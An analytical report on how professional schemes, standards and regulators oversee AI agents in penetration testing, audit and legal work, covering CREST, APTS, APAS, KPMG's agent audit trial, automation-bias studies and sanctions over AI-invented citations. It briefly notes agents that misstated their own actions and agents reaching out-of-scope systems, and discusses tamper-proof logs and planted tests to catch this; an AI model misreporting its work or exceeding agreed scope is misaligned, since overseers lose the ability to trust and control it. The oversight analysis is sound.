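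Voluntary documents can spread faster if they are free to use. The government's Software Security Code of Practice sets out what software suppliers should do for their customers. In DSIT's survey, 81% of software security companies had heard of the Code, and 48% said they referred to it when creating or selling services. These figures suggest that the CREST Charter will keep gaining signatories, but they are a poor guide to uptake of the accreditation, which requires a firm to let an assessor examine its records.

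### Buyers and regulators that insist on accreditation

Without a law, the quickest way to raise uptake is for buyers to require accreditation. DSIT asked companies what would encourage them to offer more security services. Among software security companies, 55% mentioned legislation and 33% mentioned more demand from clients. Among companies that specialise in securing AI, client demand was the top answer at 70%, ahead of legislation at 51%. The question was about new services rather than accreditation, but the answers suggest that buyers have more influence in the newer market, where CREST's AI rules also belong.

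CHECK shows how much a public buyer can demand. To do CHECK work, a firm must accept NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which requires every member of a test team to be registered with the NCSC and to hold a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. Under the standard, a named team leader is responsible for the whole job, including the team's actions and advice.

Several of CHECK's rules cover agents without mentioning AI. When agreeing the scope of a test with the customer, the firm has to describe the tools it plans to use, so that the customer understands that they are safe and come from trusted sources. If the firm wants to add an agent during the test, it has to discuss that with the customer first. The firm also has to confirm that each vulnerability is real.

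The old rule on data may be the hardest for an agent to meet, and in government work it may limit agents more than anything in CREST's new annex. A firm can't take sensitive client data off the customer's network unless the data will form part of the report. An agent that runs on a model developer's servers could break this rule by sending the model a file of staff names and salaries to analyse. The firm would have to run the model inside the customer's network, remove sensitive material before it reaches the model, or do without the agent.

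CREST has a more direct role in the CBEST programme. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a bank hires one company to work out who might attack it and another to imitate the attack, and both need CBEST accreditation from CREST. Regulators can ask for a test as part of their normal supervision or after an incident.

The European Union has taken a looser approach. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that authorities select to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Outside testers need proven expertise and insurance. They must also either hold certification from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. DORA doesn't name CREST or any other professional body, so a testing company can meet this last condition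 without joining CREST.

None of these three sets of rules requires CREST's AI module, because all three predate it. The EU adopted DORA in 2022, the CHECK standard and the CBEST guide are from 2024, and CREST opened applications for the module in July 2026. The NCSC reviews the CHECK standard between October and December each year and publishes the result the following February, so its first regular opportunity to add a requirement on AI is February 2027.

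CBEST may take longer, because CREST hasn't finished its module of AI rules for threat-led testing, and the Bank can't require the module until it does. Yet 81% of the threat-led testing providers CREST surveyed already use AI beyond experiments, according to *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026).

If the NCSC and the Bank required the module, nearly every firm in those two markets would have to take it. An ordinary manufacturer would benefit only indirectly, if the firm it hired also worked for the government or a bank and treated all its clients alike. The manufacturer could write the same requirement into its own contracts, but only ten firms in the world were accredited in September, so it would have had few bids to choose from. Large buyers may be holding off for the same reason, while firms wait for buyers to ask. A public body could get both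 sides to act by announcing, a year or so ahead, the date its requirement would start.

### Testers and tools outside the schemes

Most British cyber security companies don't belong to CREST. The *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counts 2,603 companies in the UK, and CREST had 191 UK members at the end of 2024, or about 7% of that number. Many of the 2,603 sell products or services unrelated to testing, so a fairer comparison is with the 1,141 that offer software security, where penetration testing is among the most common services. CREST's UK members would make up about 17% of that group, or 22% if UK membership has since grown at the rate CREST reported for 2024. The true share is probably lower because some members don't work in software security.

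The firms outside the schemes include many tiny ones. A consultancy with four testers may do excellent work and still find accreditation too expensive. Until recently it couldn't do much damage, because four people can attack only a limited number of machines in a week. With rented agents, they can run dozens of tests at once. A firm's size is becoming a worse guide to how much harm it could do, so a scheme that mainly attracts established firms will miss more of the risk than its market share suggests.

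The schemes also don't cover in-house teams. CREST accredits companies that sell services, so if the manufacturer's own security staff use an agent to test the factory network, no professional body has a say in how they supervise it. SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a training course page, cites a 2026 survey of 536 security and IT practitioners in which 61% used AI for red-team work, in which testers act as attackers. It describes this as a shift from minority to majority practice within a year. SANS sells courses on the subject, and not all the respondents were in-house staff, but the figure suggests that a lot of AI-assisted red-team work is done without an outside client.

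In-house testing is less worrying in one respect, because the manufacturer bears most of the damage if its own agent crashes the production line and so has good reason to be careful. That reason disappears if the agent gets into a supplier's system. DORA restricts in-house testing more than CREST can. Large banks under the European Central Bank's direct supervision must use outside testers. Other financial firms need their regulator's approval to use their own staff, and must hire outside testers for every third test.

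It is harder to say whether the schemes reach companies that sell autonomous testing tools. XBOW makes agents that look for flaws and confirm them by exploiting them harmlessly. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity's *AI-Augmented Pentesting* advertises tests that combine XBOW's agents with the firm's own testers, who set the scope, follow up leads that the AI couldn't confirm and review the results. A professional body can govern that arrangement through the service firm, which has to check its suppliers and is responsible for the report.

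If a client rents such an agent directly, there may be no service firm to govern, and nobody has promised that a qualified person will read the findings. CREST could try to accredit the seller, but its annex excludes fully autonomous attacks and relies on human testers throughout. As these tools improve, more clients will be tempted to skip the service firm and the rules that apply to it. Voluntary accreditation could then govern a shrinking share of tests, even if every testing firm were accredited.

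Compulsory rules reach furthest where the law reserves the whole job for the profession. The law reserves no part of security testing, and only some legal work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's rules cover every solicitor and authorised firm from the day they take effect, without anyone having to sign up. But they don't apply if a manufacturer asks an AI agent to draft a supply contract and never consults a lawyer, because drafting an ordinary contract isn't a reserved legal activity. In contrast, the law requires many companies to have an audit signed by a registered auditor, so they can't replace the auditor with an agent.

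### Access to the most capable models

Model developers are also outside the professional schemes, but they control access to the less restricted models that nearly every tester wants. OpenAI reviews the identity, intended use and risk of applicants for Daybreak Red, and this review can reach any unaccredited consultancy, in-house team or maker of testing tools that wants those models.

Professional accreditation could help an applicant meet all three of those criteria, though it isn't one of them. A CREST member has already shown an outsider that it is a real company, sells security testing and has procedures for protecting clients' data. OpenAI would also learn from accreditation whether the firm has competent people to supervise the model once it has access, which an applicant's stated purpose doesn't show.

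A developer could go further and make the AI module a condition of access to its models for firms that test other companies' networks. Uptake would then probably jump within months, because a firm without the best models would struggle to compete on price or speed. The developer could do this worldwide without waiting for any government, and it could withdraw access from a firm that lost its accreditation.

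Requiring CREST accreditation for access would give the practitioners who run much of CREST influence over which of their competitors could use the best tools. Independent researchers and small firms in countries where CREST has few members would suffer most. CREST had only 25 members in the Middle East and Africa at the end of 2024. The developer might also come to rely on the certificate and check less for itself, which would be a mistake if the sceptics are right about paper compliance. Accepting accreditation as one of several ways to qualify would avoid most of these problems but would put less pressure on firms to join.

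Even a strict condition would miss firms that use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. These firms don't need a developer's approval. If one also stays out of CREST and avoids government and banking work, probably only its clients will ask how it supervises its agents.

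## Whether assessors and reviewers can tell what an agent did

A firm that joins a scheme or comes under a professional duty accepts rules about its agents, and someone has to check whether it follows them. An outside assessor needs to learn how the firm used its agents, and the person who signs off the work needs to catch the agents' mistakes. A firm can make one of these possible without the other. It may log every command its agents run while its reviewer approves the work unread, or its reviewer may check the work carefully but keep no records for an assessor to examine.

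### What an assessor can inspect

Suppose an assessor wants to know how a security firm ran its agent on the manufacturer's network. The firm's written policies are the easiest evidence to get, but they don't record what happened on that job.

Records from real jobs are better evidence, but their value depends on who picks the jobs. Suppose a firm leaves its agent unsupervised on one job in ten. The firm will never offer one of those as its example, but an assessor who picks five jobs at random has a 41% chance of including at least one, and an assessor who picks 20 has an 88% chance. The NCSC already samples CHECK members' reports at random, but those reports leave out most of what an agent did.

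An assessor can check what an agent did if there is a full log of its commands, their results and any approvals. The log of a 15-hour run is too long to read line by line, but an assessor can search it with ordinary software for addresses outside the agreed scope or exploits that ran before anyone approved them. The log won't show a tester pasting client data into a personal chatbot account. It also won't show whether the person who clicked "approve" had read anything, though 80 approvals in two minutes would strongly suggest that they hadn't.

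Who writes the log also matters, because developers have reported agents that misstated their own actions. An agent's summary of its work therefore can't replace a record the agent can't edit. The firm could keep such a record by routing the agent's traffic through a separate machine that logs all of it.

Live observation is the only way to see whether the tester is paying attention and can stop the agent quickly. But people supervise more carefully when somebody is watching them, and the assessor learns little about the firm's other jobs. The manufacturer would also have to agree to let the assessor watch an attack on its network.

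All four methods are poor at showing what the agent missed. An assessor can tell from a log that the agent never contacted the backup server only if the assessor knows that the server exists. An assessor could instead build a practice network with known flaws and have the firm test it with its usual agent and staff. The assessor could also leave a password to an out-of-scope system in a shared folder to see whether the agent uses it. The firm would probably bring its best people unless the assessor posed as an ordinary client.

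### What testing firms told CREST

The easiest method is to ask the firms. In November 2026 CREST published a study of AI in threat-led penetration testing, based on two roundtables and a survey of 26 providers. It found that 81% had moved beyond experiments, and most of these were using AI for limited tasks. Pogorelec reports that the most common live use was writing reports and assessments, followed by reconnaissance and preparation. Among the firms, 65% expect AI to support at least 40% of the tasks in these tests within a year.

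None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out testing activities autonomously, but one commercial provider did. *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study from 商傳媒, states in its headline that every provider bans full automation, which is more than CREST found. Even if the 11 firms were a random sample and all answered accurately, the result would be compatible with as many as 24% of regulated providers allowing autonomous testing.

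Respondents also chose the uses of AI that most clearly need a client's explicit approval. Of the 26 firms, 24 (92%) chose sending client information to an outside AI service, and 16 (62%) chose autonomous testing actions. The other ten firms might still ask a client before running an agent alone, since the question was about the clearest cases. Still, it is odd that more firms chose sending out client information, such as a network map, than letting an agent attack the network.

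These answers are weak evidence of what firms do, because the firms were answering the body that accredits them. CREST is preparing extra requirements for AI in threat-led testing, and its *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity* lists dozens of companies, many of them security providers, whose staff have contributed to the working group that informs its standards. A firm that admits to running agents unsupervised might worry about its next renewal, and the admission might give CREST a reason to write a stricter rule. Anonymity would remove the worry about renewal, but the answers could still lead to a stricter rule.

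An honest firm could also mislead CREST. If a tester approves an agent's actions in batches of 50, the firm may believe that nothing runs autonomously. The manager who fills in the survey may also not know what testers do late at night before a deadline.

The zero is somewhat credible. According to the Bank of England, the participants in a CBEST test include the regulator and a control group inside the bank. A firm that let an agent work autonomously would therefore have to hide it from more people than in an ordinary test. The one provider that reported autonomous testing is also more believable than the 11 that denied it, because it had less to gain from its answer.

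The study's advice may be more useful than its percentages. CREST wants providers to record automated actions, human interventions, and decisions that affected the test. If CREST included this in its coming requirements and inspected the records of jobs it chose itself, it would have much less need to ask firms how autonomous their agents are.

### Requirements on the tool itself

A professional body could also require the agent to produce evidence as it works. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has drafted a standard for this, the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (APTS). APTS applies to platforms that vendors sell, that service firms operate, and that companies build to test themselves, so it could cover the in-house teams and tool makers that CREST's accreditation doesn't reach.

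OWASP's *APTS* sets out 173 requirements in eight areas: scope, safety controls, human oversight, levels of autonomy, auditability, resistance to manipulation, suppliers, and reporting. OWASP divides them into three cumulative tiers.

| Tier | New requirements | Total | What the platform has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 | Stay within scope, stop immediately on command and provide an audit trail |
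| 2 | 85 | 157 | Keep tamper-proof audit trails and produce findings that others can verify |
| 3 | 16 | 173 | Give the highest assurance, for critical infrastructure and fully autonomous operation |

The difference between the lower two tiers matters a lot to an assessor because a Tier 1 platform has an audit trail, but OWASP doesn't require the trail to be tamper-proof until Tier 2. A buyer who sees "APTS conformant" on a website would need to ask which tier the vendor means.

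Many of the requirements are specific enough for a buyer to test, which is much harder to do with a promise of "suitably competent" oversight. OWASP gives each requirement a number, a tier and a classification such as "MUST". The first, APTS-SE-001, requires the platform to specify and validate the rules of engagement, the agreed limits of a test. The manufacturer could write that number into its contract, enter a forbidden address during a trial run and see whether the platform refuses it. It could also press the stop button and time how long the platform takes to stop.

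APTS has no certification body and requires no outside audit, and OWASP accepts a vendor's assessment of its own product. A vendor could therefore declare conformance with as little scrutiny as a firm that signs CREST's Charter, although a false declaration would be easier to expose. The standard is at version 0.1.0, and OWASP still classes it as an incubator project.

A platform can stay within every limit and still do a poor test. To address this, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)*, published on 4 November 2026, sets out when an auditor or customer can rely on the reported results of an autonomous test.

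Under APAS, neither an agent's description of a flaw nor agreement from a second model inside the same system is enough to confirm that the flaw exists. Someone normally has to reproduce the flaw on the target without relying on the agent's account. For the stronger kinds of claim, the evidence must also come from a source that the agent doesn't control alone, such as a recording of the network traffic.

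APAS also requires firms making those stronger claims to measure coverage against a list of systems that the agent didn't compile. Suppose the manufacturer has 400 machines, and the agent discovers 250 and tests 240 of them. Measured against its own list, the agent has covered 96% of the network, but the true figure is 60%. If it had failed to discover the 10 machines it didn't test, its own figure would have risen to 100% while the true figure stayed at 60%.

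The manufacturer's own inventory is the weakest kind of independent list because it omits any server that everyone has forgotten, which may well be the easiest to break into. For the strongest claims, the evaluator has to direct or extend the search. A report with no confirmed findings has to state which areas the agent tested and which it didn't, so that a client can tell a 10-hour search from a 20-minute one.

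No firm can get an APAS certificate until the Cloud Security Alliance publishes the evaluator's guide, the detailed profiles and a format for the results. Until the profiles exist, firms using the standard must describe their coverage in words, not as a percentage. All four lead authors work for Terra Security, a vendor in this market, but the standard's rules are stricter about accepting an agent's own account of what it did than anything CREST or the audit regulators have published.

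### Whether firms know if the tools help

An assessor can only ask for measurements that somebody has made. In June 2025 the FRC published a review of how the six largest UK audit firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. The firms tracked how much staff used the tools but had no formal measure of whether the tools improved audits.

The review came before most firms had agents, and audit quality is hard to measure because a missed error may surface years later or never. But a firm that doesn't know whether a tool has improved its audits can't tell an inspector whether it has. The firm will also struggle to decide how much human review the tool needs, a decision the FRC's 2026 guidance leaves largely to the firm.

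The SANS Institute found a similar habit in security work. Its 2026 survey report urges organisations to track precision and recall instead of judging AI by how widely they have deployed it. Precision is the share of an agent's reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the real flaws that it reported. Any firm that reviews findings can calculate precision by counting the ones it rejected. Recall is harder to calculate because the firm has to know what the agent missed, so it needs to plant some errors or do some of the work twice.

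### KPMG's trial with over 100 agents

In 2026 KPMG's UK firm ran more than 100 AI agents through every phase of an audit of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies on the London stock market. Its ordinary team carried out the real audit, and KPMG did not use the agents' work to sign off the accounts. Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm* reports that two partners, a director, senior managers and junior staff built the system over four months.

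*KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the agents gathered and analysed data, documented what they did, proposed next steps and drafted findings. People set the agents' objectives, gave them information about the company and its earlier audits, and reviewed the results. *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026) adds that this review continued throughout the trial. The system also logged every interaction with a timestamp, down to the individual character, so an inspector would have had a detailed record to examine.

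Cath Burnet, KPMG UK's head of audit, said in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026) that the agents' work matched the normal audit "in most cases". The agents could test every transaction in an area where people would have tested a sample, and Burnet thought they dug deeper and asked better questions in some areas. At least once, an auditor had to step in because an agent had failed to match regulations with the company's documents.

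That failure is notable because comparing a rule with a document seems like a task that a language model should do well. KPMG hasn't said how the auditor noticed it, and what the trial shows about human review depends on that. If the agent reported that it was stuck, the trial shows little. If it gave a confident wrong answer and the auditor spotted it, the review worked. If the ordinary team's results exposed the mistake, a firm that relied on agents alone might have missed it.

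KPMG also reported the results about itself. It has published no error rates, and the phrase "in most cases" doesn't show how often the two audits disagreed or which was right when they did. Agreement doesn't prove quality, since both audits could have missed the same thing. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Its US firm launched an audit platform built around agents on 17 November, as KPMG (2026) announced, one day before the press reported the British trial.

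The design was still good, and KPMG plans to extend it to as many as 20 larger audits. PwC has also run parallel audits. If the firms recorded every disagreement and let the FRC see how they had resolved it, they would have something close to the measure of quality that the 2025 review found missing. The best time to collect those figures is now, because a firm can't make the comparison once it stops doing the human audit.

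### How often professionals miss an AI's errors

Nearly every rule on AI agents in these professions depends on a competent person noticing when the agent is wrong. A signature is poor evidence that the signer can do this, since lawyers have signed filings that contained invented citations. Researchers can measure how well professionals notice errors by planting some in AI output and counting how many they catch. Some of the clearest recent experiments come from medicine, where doctors also review a machine's work and are responsible for the result.

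Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 practising doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Their task was very similar to that of a tester reviewing a report drafted by an agent.

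Training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a course on using AI. Half could see advice from a language model that was correct in all six cases, and the other half could see advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors with correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%.

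A third experiment was more encouraging. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Their accuracy improved overall with the advice, and wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate in only 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes worse.

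The pathologists had formed their own view before they saw the machine's output, while the doctors answering messages started from a finished draft. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the gap, but it would take a firm little effort to have its staff form their own view first. A tester could rate the severity of a flaw before seeing the agent's rating, and an auditor could decide what a contract requires before opening the agent's summary.

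All three samples are small, and none includes auditors, solicitors or penetration testers. The experiments may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because errors were common in two of them, at 22% and 50% of cases, and people tend to miss more when there is less to find. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers searching for tools in images resembling baggage X-rays missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. As agents improve, their reviewers will see fewer errors and may get worse at spotting those that remain.

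### What a small sample lets through

Reviewers often can't check everything an agent did, and if they check only a small random sample, they will miss most of its errors. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 judgements during a job, such as whether a server is safe or whether a contract contains a bonus, and 1% of them, or 20, are wrong. If a reviewer checks a random 5%, or 100 judgements, the sample will contain one error on average. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in the sample will therefore find 0.8 errors on average and miss the other 19.2.

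The reviewer also has a 44% chance of finding no errors. The file will then accurately record that a qualified person checked 100 of the agent's judgements and found them all correct. That record is reassuring, but about 20 errors remain.

Random samples are much better for estimating how often an agent is wrong. Over 50 jobs like this one, the reviewer would expect to find 40 errors among 5,000 judgements. The firm could then estimate the agent's error rate at around 1% and see whether an update had made the agent worse. This requires combining the results across jobs, which a rule that a reviewer must sign off each job doesn't make the firm do.

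Checking all 2,000 judgements would catch 16 errors and miss four. At two minutes each, the checks would take 67 hours, leaving the firm little reason to use an agent.

### Aiming the review at risky steps

Defenders of human sign-off reply that a sensible firm checks the steps that could do the most harm or that the agent most often gets wrong, rather than a random sample. In the example, suppose 200 of the 2,000 judgements are high-risk and contain 12 of the 20 errors. A reviewer who checks all 200 and catches 80% of the errors in them would find 9.6 on average, compared with 1.6 if the 200 were chosen at random.

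The next table repeats the calculation for a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors, as the doctors answering patients' messages did.

| What the reviewer checks | Judgements checked | Errors that pass if the reviewer catches 80% | Errors that pass if the reviewer catches a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 100 | 19.2 | 19.7 |
| All high-risk judgements | 200 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| Everything | 2,000 | 4.0 | 13.3 |

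Aiming review at high-risk judgements clearly helps, and by more than the table shows if errors in those judgements also do the most harm. A wrong decision to run an exploit on the production line matters more than a wrong label on a printer. But a careful reviewer who checks 200 judgements lets fewer errors through than a careless one who checks all 2,000, so a firm may gain more from giving reviewers time and testing them with planted errors than from making them check more.

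The method depends on knowing which steps are risky. Some are easy to define in advance, such as using a new password, running an exploit or contacting a new address, and ordinary software can pause the agent before each of these until a person decides whether it should continue. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes how a review of 111 studies found that agents lose track of credentials, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. A tester could therefore also check at each change of stage that the agent is still using every password it has found and every route it has opened.

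Letting the agent decide which of its steps need review is much riskier because, like the contract-picking tool in the FRC's example, it won't flag its confident mistakes. Targeted review can also miss omissions, because a server the agent never examined leaves no step to check. To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a list of systems from another source, as APAS requires for its stronger claims.

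Approvals can also distort a threat-led test. A real attacker doesn't wait 40 minutes for permission, so each pause gives the bank's defenders extra time and can make them look better than they are. The CREST study recommends that providers document such changes and consider how they affect the conclusions. A firm can reduce the delay by approving a type of action in advance, within tight limits, and keeping live approval for actions it couldn't undo.

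However a firm decides which steps are low-risk, it also needs to check a small random sample of them, or it may never learn that it misclassified some.

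## Whether breaches are punished

An assessor who discovers that nobody reviewed an agent's work must still act on the finding. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who weighs only money will obey a rule when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the saving from breaking it.

Suppose a security firm could save £40,000 a year by not reviewing its agent's findings, but would lose £500,000 of business if CREST removed its accreditation. The firm does better by paying for the review if the yearly chance of being caught and removed is higher than 8%, which is the saving divided by the loss. The next table repeats the calculation for milder penalties, again with invented figures.

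| What happens to a firm that CREST catches | Cost to the firm | Yearly chance of being caught that makes review worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its accreditation | £500,000 | Above 8% |
| CREST suspends it for three months | £125,000 | Above 32% |
| It has to change its procedures | £50,000 | Above 80% |
| It gets a private warning | £10,000 | No chance is high enough |

If the only penalty were a warning, the firm would be £30,000 better off each year by skipping the reviews, even if CREST caught it every time. A warning can still deter if a second breach leads to removal, but the firm can skip the reviews until CREST first catches it.

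By Becker's reasoning, a body that seldom inspects can compensate with heavier penalties. An accreditation body has little room to do this, because the most it can take away is the value of membership. If a firm would lose only £30,000 because its clients hardly care about accreditation, no amount of inspection will give it a financial reason to carry out a review that costs more than that.

Many testers would review the findings anyway, out of pride or because a client might sue, so the size of the penalty matters most for careless firms.

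### CREST's penalties and complaints process

CREST can suspend or remove a firm, bar its staff from CREST exams, sue over a broken non-disclosure agreement and reclaim the cost of an investigation. The code's list of penalties isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include a fine, which leaves a wide gap between telling a firm to improve and suspending its membership.

CREST's *Complaints Handling Process* (2025) sets out what would happen if the manufacturer complained that nobody had reviewed the agent's findings. The manufacturer must first try to settle the matter with the firm, because CREST's process is a last resort. CREST's head of governance then investigates, overseen by the chief executive. CREST can require evidence and interview staff, remotely or on a prearranged visit. It sends the firm its initial view, and the firm replies with evidence of its procedures and policies. Where appropriate,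 CREST and the firm agree actions with deadlines. CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks.

This is a sensible way to settle a dispute between a supplier and an unhappy customer. It is less suited to punishing a firm, because the firm must agree to the process CREST will use and helps decide what it must do afterwards. CREST would also have to use its power to demand the agent's log, because policies, which any firm can produce, don't show what the agent did.

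The process covers complaints from clients, potential clients and CREST itself. If the agent logs into the parts supplier's ordering portal, the supplier would have to persuade CREST to open a complaint itself, because the supplier is neither a client nor a potential client. A tester at the firm could use CREST's whistleblowing policy, which allows anonymous reports. If a breach leaves no trace in the client's report, that tester may be the only person able and willing to report it.

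CREST keeps the details of its recommendations confidential unless they involve removing a firm, revoking someone's qualification or taking legal action. A firm that CREST has told to supervise its agents properly can therefore bid for its next job without the new client knowing about the recommendation. This makes being caught less of a punishment, because the firm avoids most of the damage to its reputation.

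As of early December 2026, CREST does not appear to have announced a decision on any complaint about AI, though it could have decided one without anyone outside the case hearing of it. The AI-enabled testing accreditation is also new, and the first ten firms gained it only in September.

### The inquiry into NCC Group

The best-known test of CREST's discipline did not involve AI. In August 2020, documents with the branding of NCC Group, a British security firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some contained material from CREST's exams for penetration testers, including notes that candidates had written from memory afterwards.

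CREST appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. Muncaster reports in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal* that the investigator identified 25 files of concern out of about 400 and interviewed 22 people in confidence. The chair of CREST's British arm, a director at NCC Group, stood aside. A panel of elected representatives from other member companies then considered the findings and made recommendations.

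CREST concluded that some NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code and their non-disclosure agreements on two occasions between 2012 and 2014. One employee had improperly discussed the exams, and someone else had made notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible", meaning responsible as an employer for its employees' conduct. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage*.

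The breaches fell below CREST's threshold for expulsion, so CREST imposed new security and process requirements instead. NCC Group (2021) accepted these requirements and stressed CREST's findings that the activities had not continued after 2014, that there was no evidence the company had known of or condoned them, and that no candidate had demonstrably gained an unfair advantage.

The inquiry took a year, which CREST admitted was "significantly longer than people would have liked". CREST published its conclusions in August 2021 but withheld the investigator's full report because it contained information given in confidence. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) describes how that decision angered many in the industry.

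The penalty may well have been fair. The breaches were old and involved few people, and CREST did investigate a prominent member at some length. Muncaster thinks tougher action would have seemed unfair without evidence that the company knew. But applying the same reasoning to AI agents would favour a firm whose managers never ask how their testers supervise the agents.

The delay is a bigger problem for deterrence. CREST learned of the breaches about six years after the last of them, and only because somebody had put the files online. A firm that began saving £40,000 a year in 2014 would have kept £280,000 by the time CREST reached a decision in 2021. The affair didn't end NCC Group's relationship with CREST, and in June 2026 NCC Group (2026) announced that it was a founding signatory of the AI Charter.

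### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

Lawyers have the longest public record of being punished for misusing AI, mostly for giving courts citations or quotations that a language model invented. The leading ruling in England and Wales is the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025).

In one case, the lawyers for a man suing Haringey council cited five authorities that didn't exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, noted that there was no accepted explanation of where they had come from. In another, 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking.

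The court acted quickly. A judge referred both cases to Dame Victoria Sharp, the president of the King's Bench Division, on 12 May 2025, according to Sharp's order in *Alharoun -v- Qatar National Bank; and Ayinde -v- London Borough of Hackney* (2025). In a ruling 25 days later, she and a second judge referred the barrister in the first case to the Bar Standards Board and solicitors in both cases to the SRA. They decided against starting contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison.

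A referral is only a request for a regulator to look into a lawyer's conduct, and few of these matters have yet reached a disciplinary tribunal. The SRA received 42 reports of possible wrongdoing involving AI between July 2025 and July 2026 (Dino, 2026, *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*). Several investigations were still open in August. The reports concerned supervision, confidentiality and false citations, and the SRA has since issued a warning notice on all three. It told supervisors that they may be in breach themselves if a junior colleague's false citations reach a court without adequate review.

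In September 2026 the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal decided its first case on AI-invented material. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) describes the case of Abhishek Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer who was already facing a charge over a criminal conviction for employing a client with no right to work. Kumar used AI to draft a defence, and the SRA's barrister found false quotations and citations in it. Kumar then admitted using AI, in a reply that was also drafted with AI and contained more false material.

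The tribunal struck Kumar off, the most severe professional punishment, and said that either charge alone would have been enough. It rejected the argument that Kumar "simply did not have the expertise to verify the AI output", because a regulated lawyer has to meet the profession's standards. But Kumar misused AI in a defence that the SRA was bound to read closely, so the case is weak evidence that it would notice the same conduct in ordinary client work.

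### Fines and professional discipline

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions in which somebody relied on AI-invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 the count had reached 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

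Most of these people are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classes 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people representing themselves and 18 as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Only one of the 100 came before the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal.

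A judge's fine for a bad filing doesn't stop a lawyer from taking on new clients, but professional discipline can. Vaquill found that the database marks 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers (20%) as leading to a professional sanction. Some of these are also among the 158 entries (27%) that list a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of just over $110,000. These sums include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.

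The 20% figure is rough. Vaquill doesn't define "professional sanction", and if the term includes referrals, the share of lawyers punished by a professional body would be lower. The true share could also be higher, because the database tracks court decisions and may miss discipline that follows months later. Many of the other entries record only a warning.

If checking every citation in a brief takes two hours at $300 an hour, a lawyer saves $600 by skipping it. A $3,000 fine alone outweighs that saving only if the chance of being caught is above 20%. The threshold is lower in practice because the lawyer also risks an angry client, an embarrassing news story and, in the worst cases, suspension.

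The harshest penalties often go to lawyers who were dishonest about what they had done. Mach (2026) reports in *‘Out of character’* that the tribunal for Ontario's lawyers suspended one for six months for lying about using ChatGPT, although she had no disciplinary record in a 30-year career. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which 90 days took effect. US appeals court judges fined another lawyer $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have penalized her less if she had been more forthcoming.

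Punishing lies is reasonable, but it mainly encourages lawyers to own up once they are caught. A lawyer who never checks and always apologises may be punished fairly lightly. Some courts are stricter about failure to check. The European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years over repeated errors and invented citations, according to Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR bars Romanian lawyer for two years over AI-generated citations*.

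### Auditors, so far

As of early December 2026, neither the FRC nor its US counterpart, the PCAOB, appears to have penalised a firm for misusing AI in an audit. Investigations into audits often take years, so if an agent compromised an audit in spring 2026, the regulator might not penalise the firm before the end of the decade.

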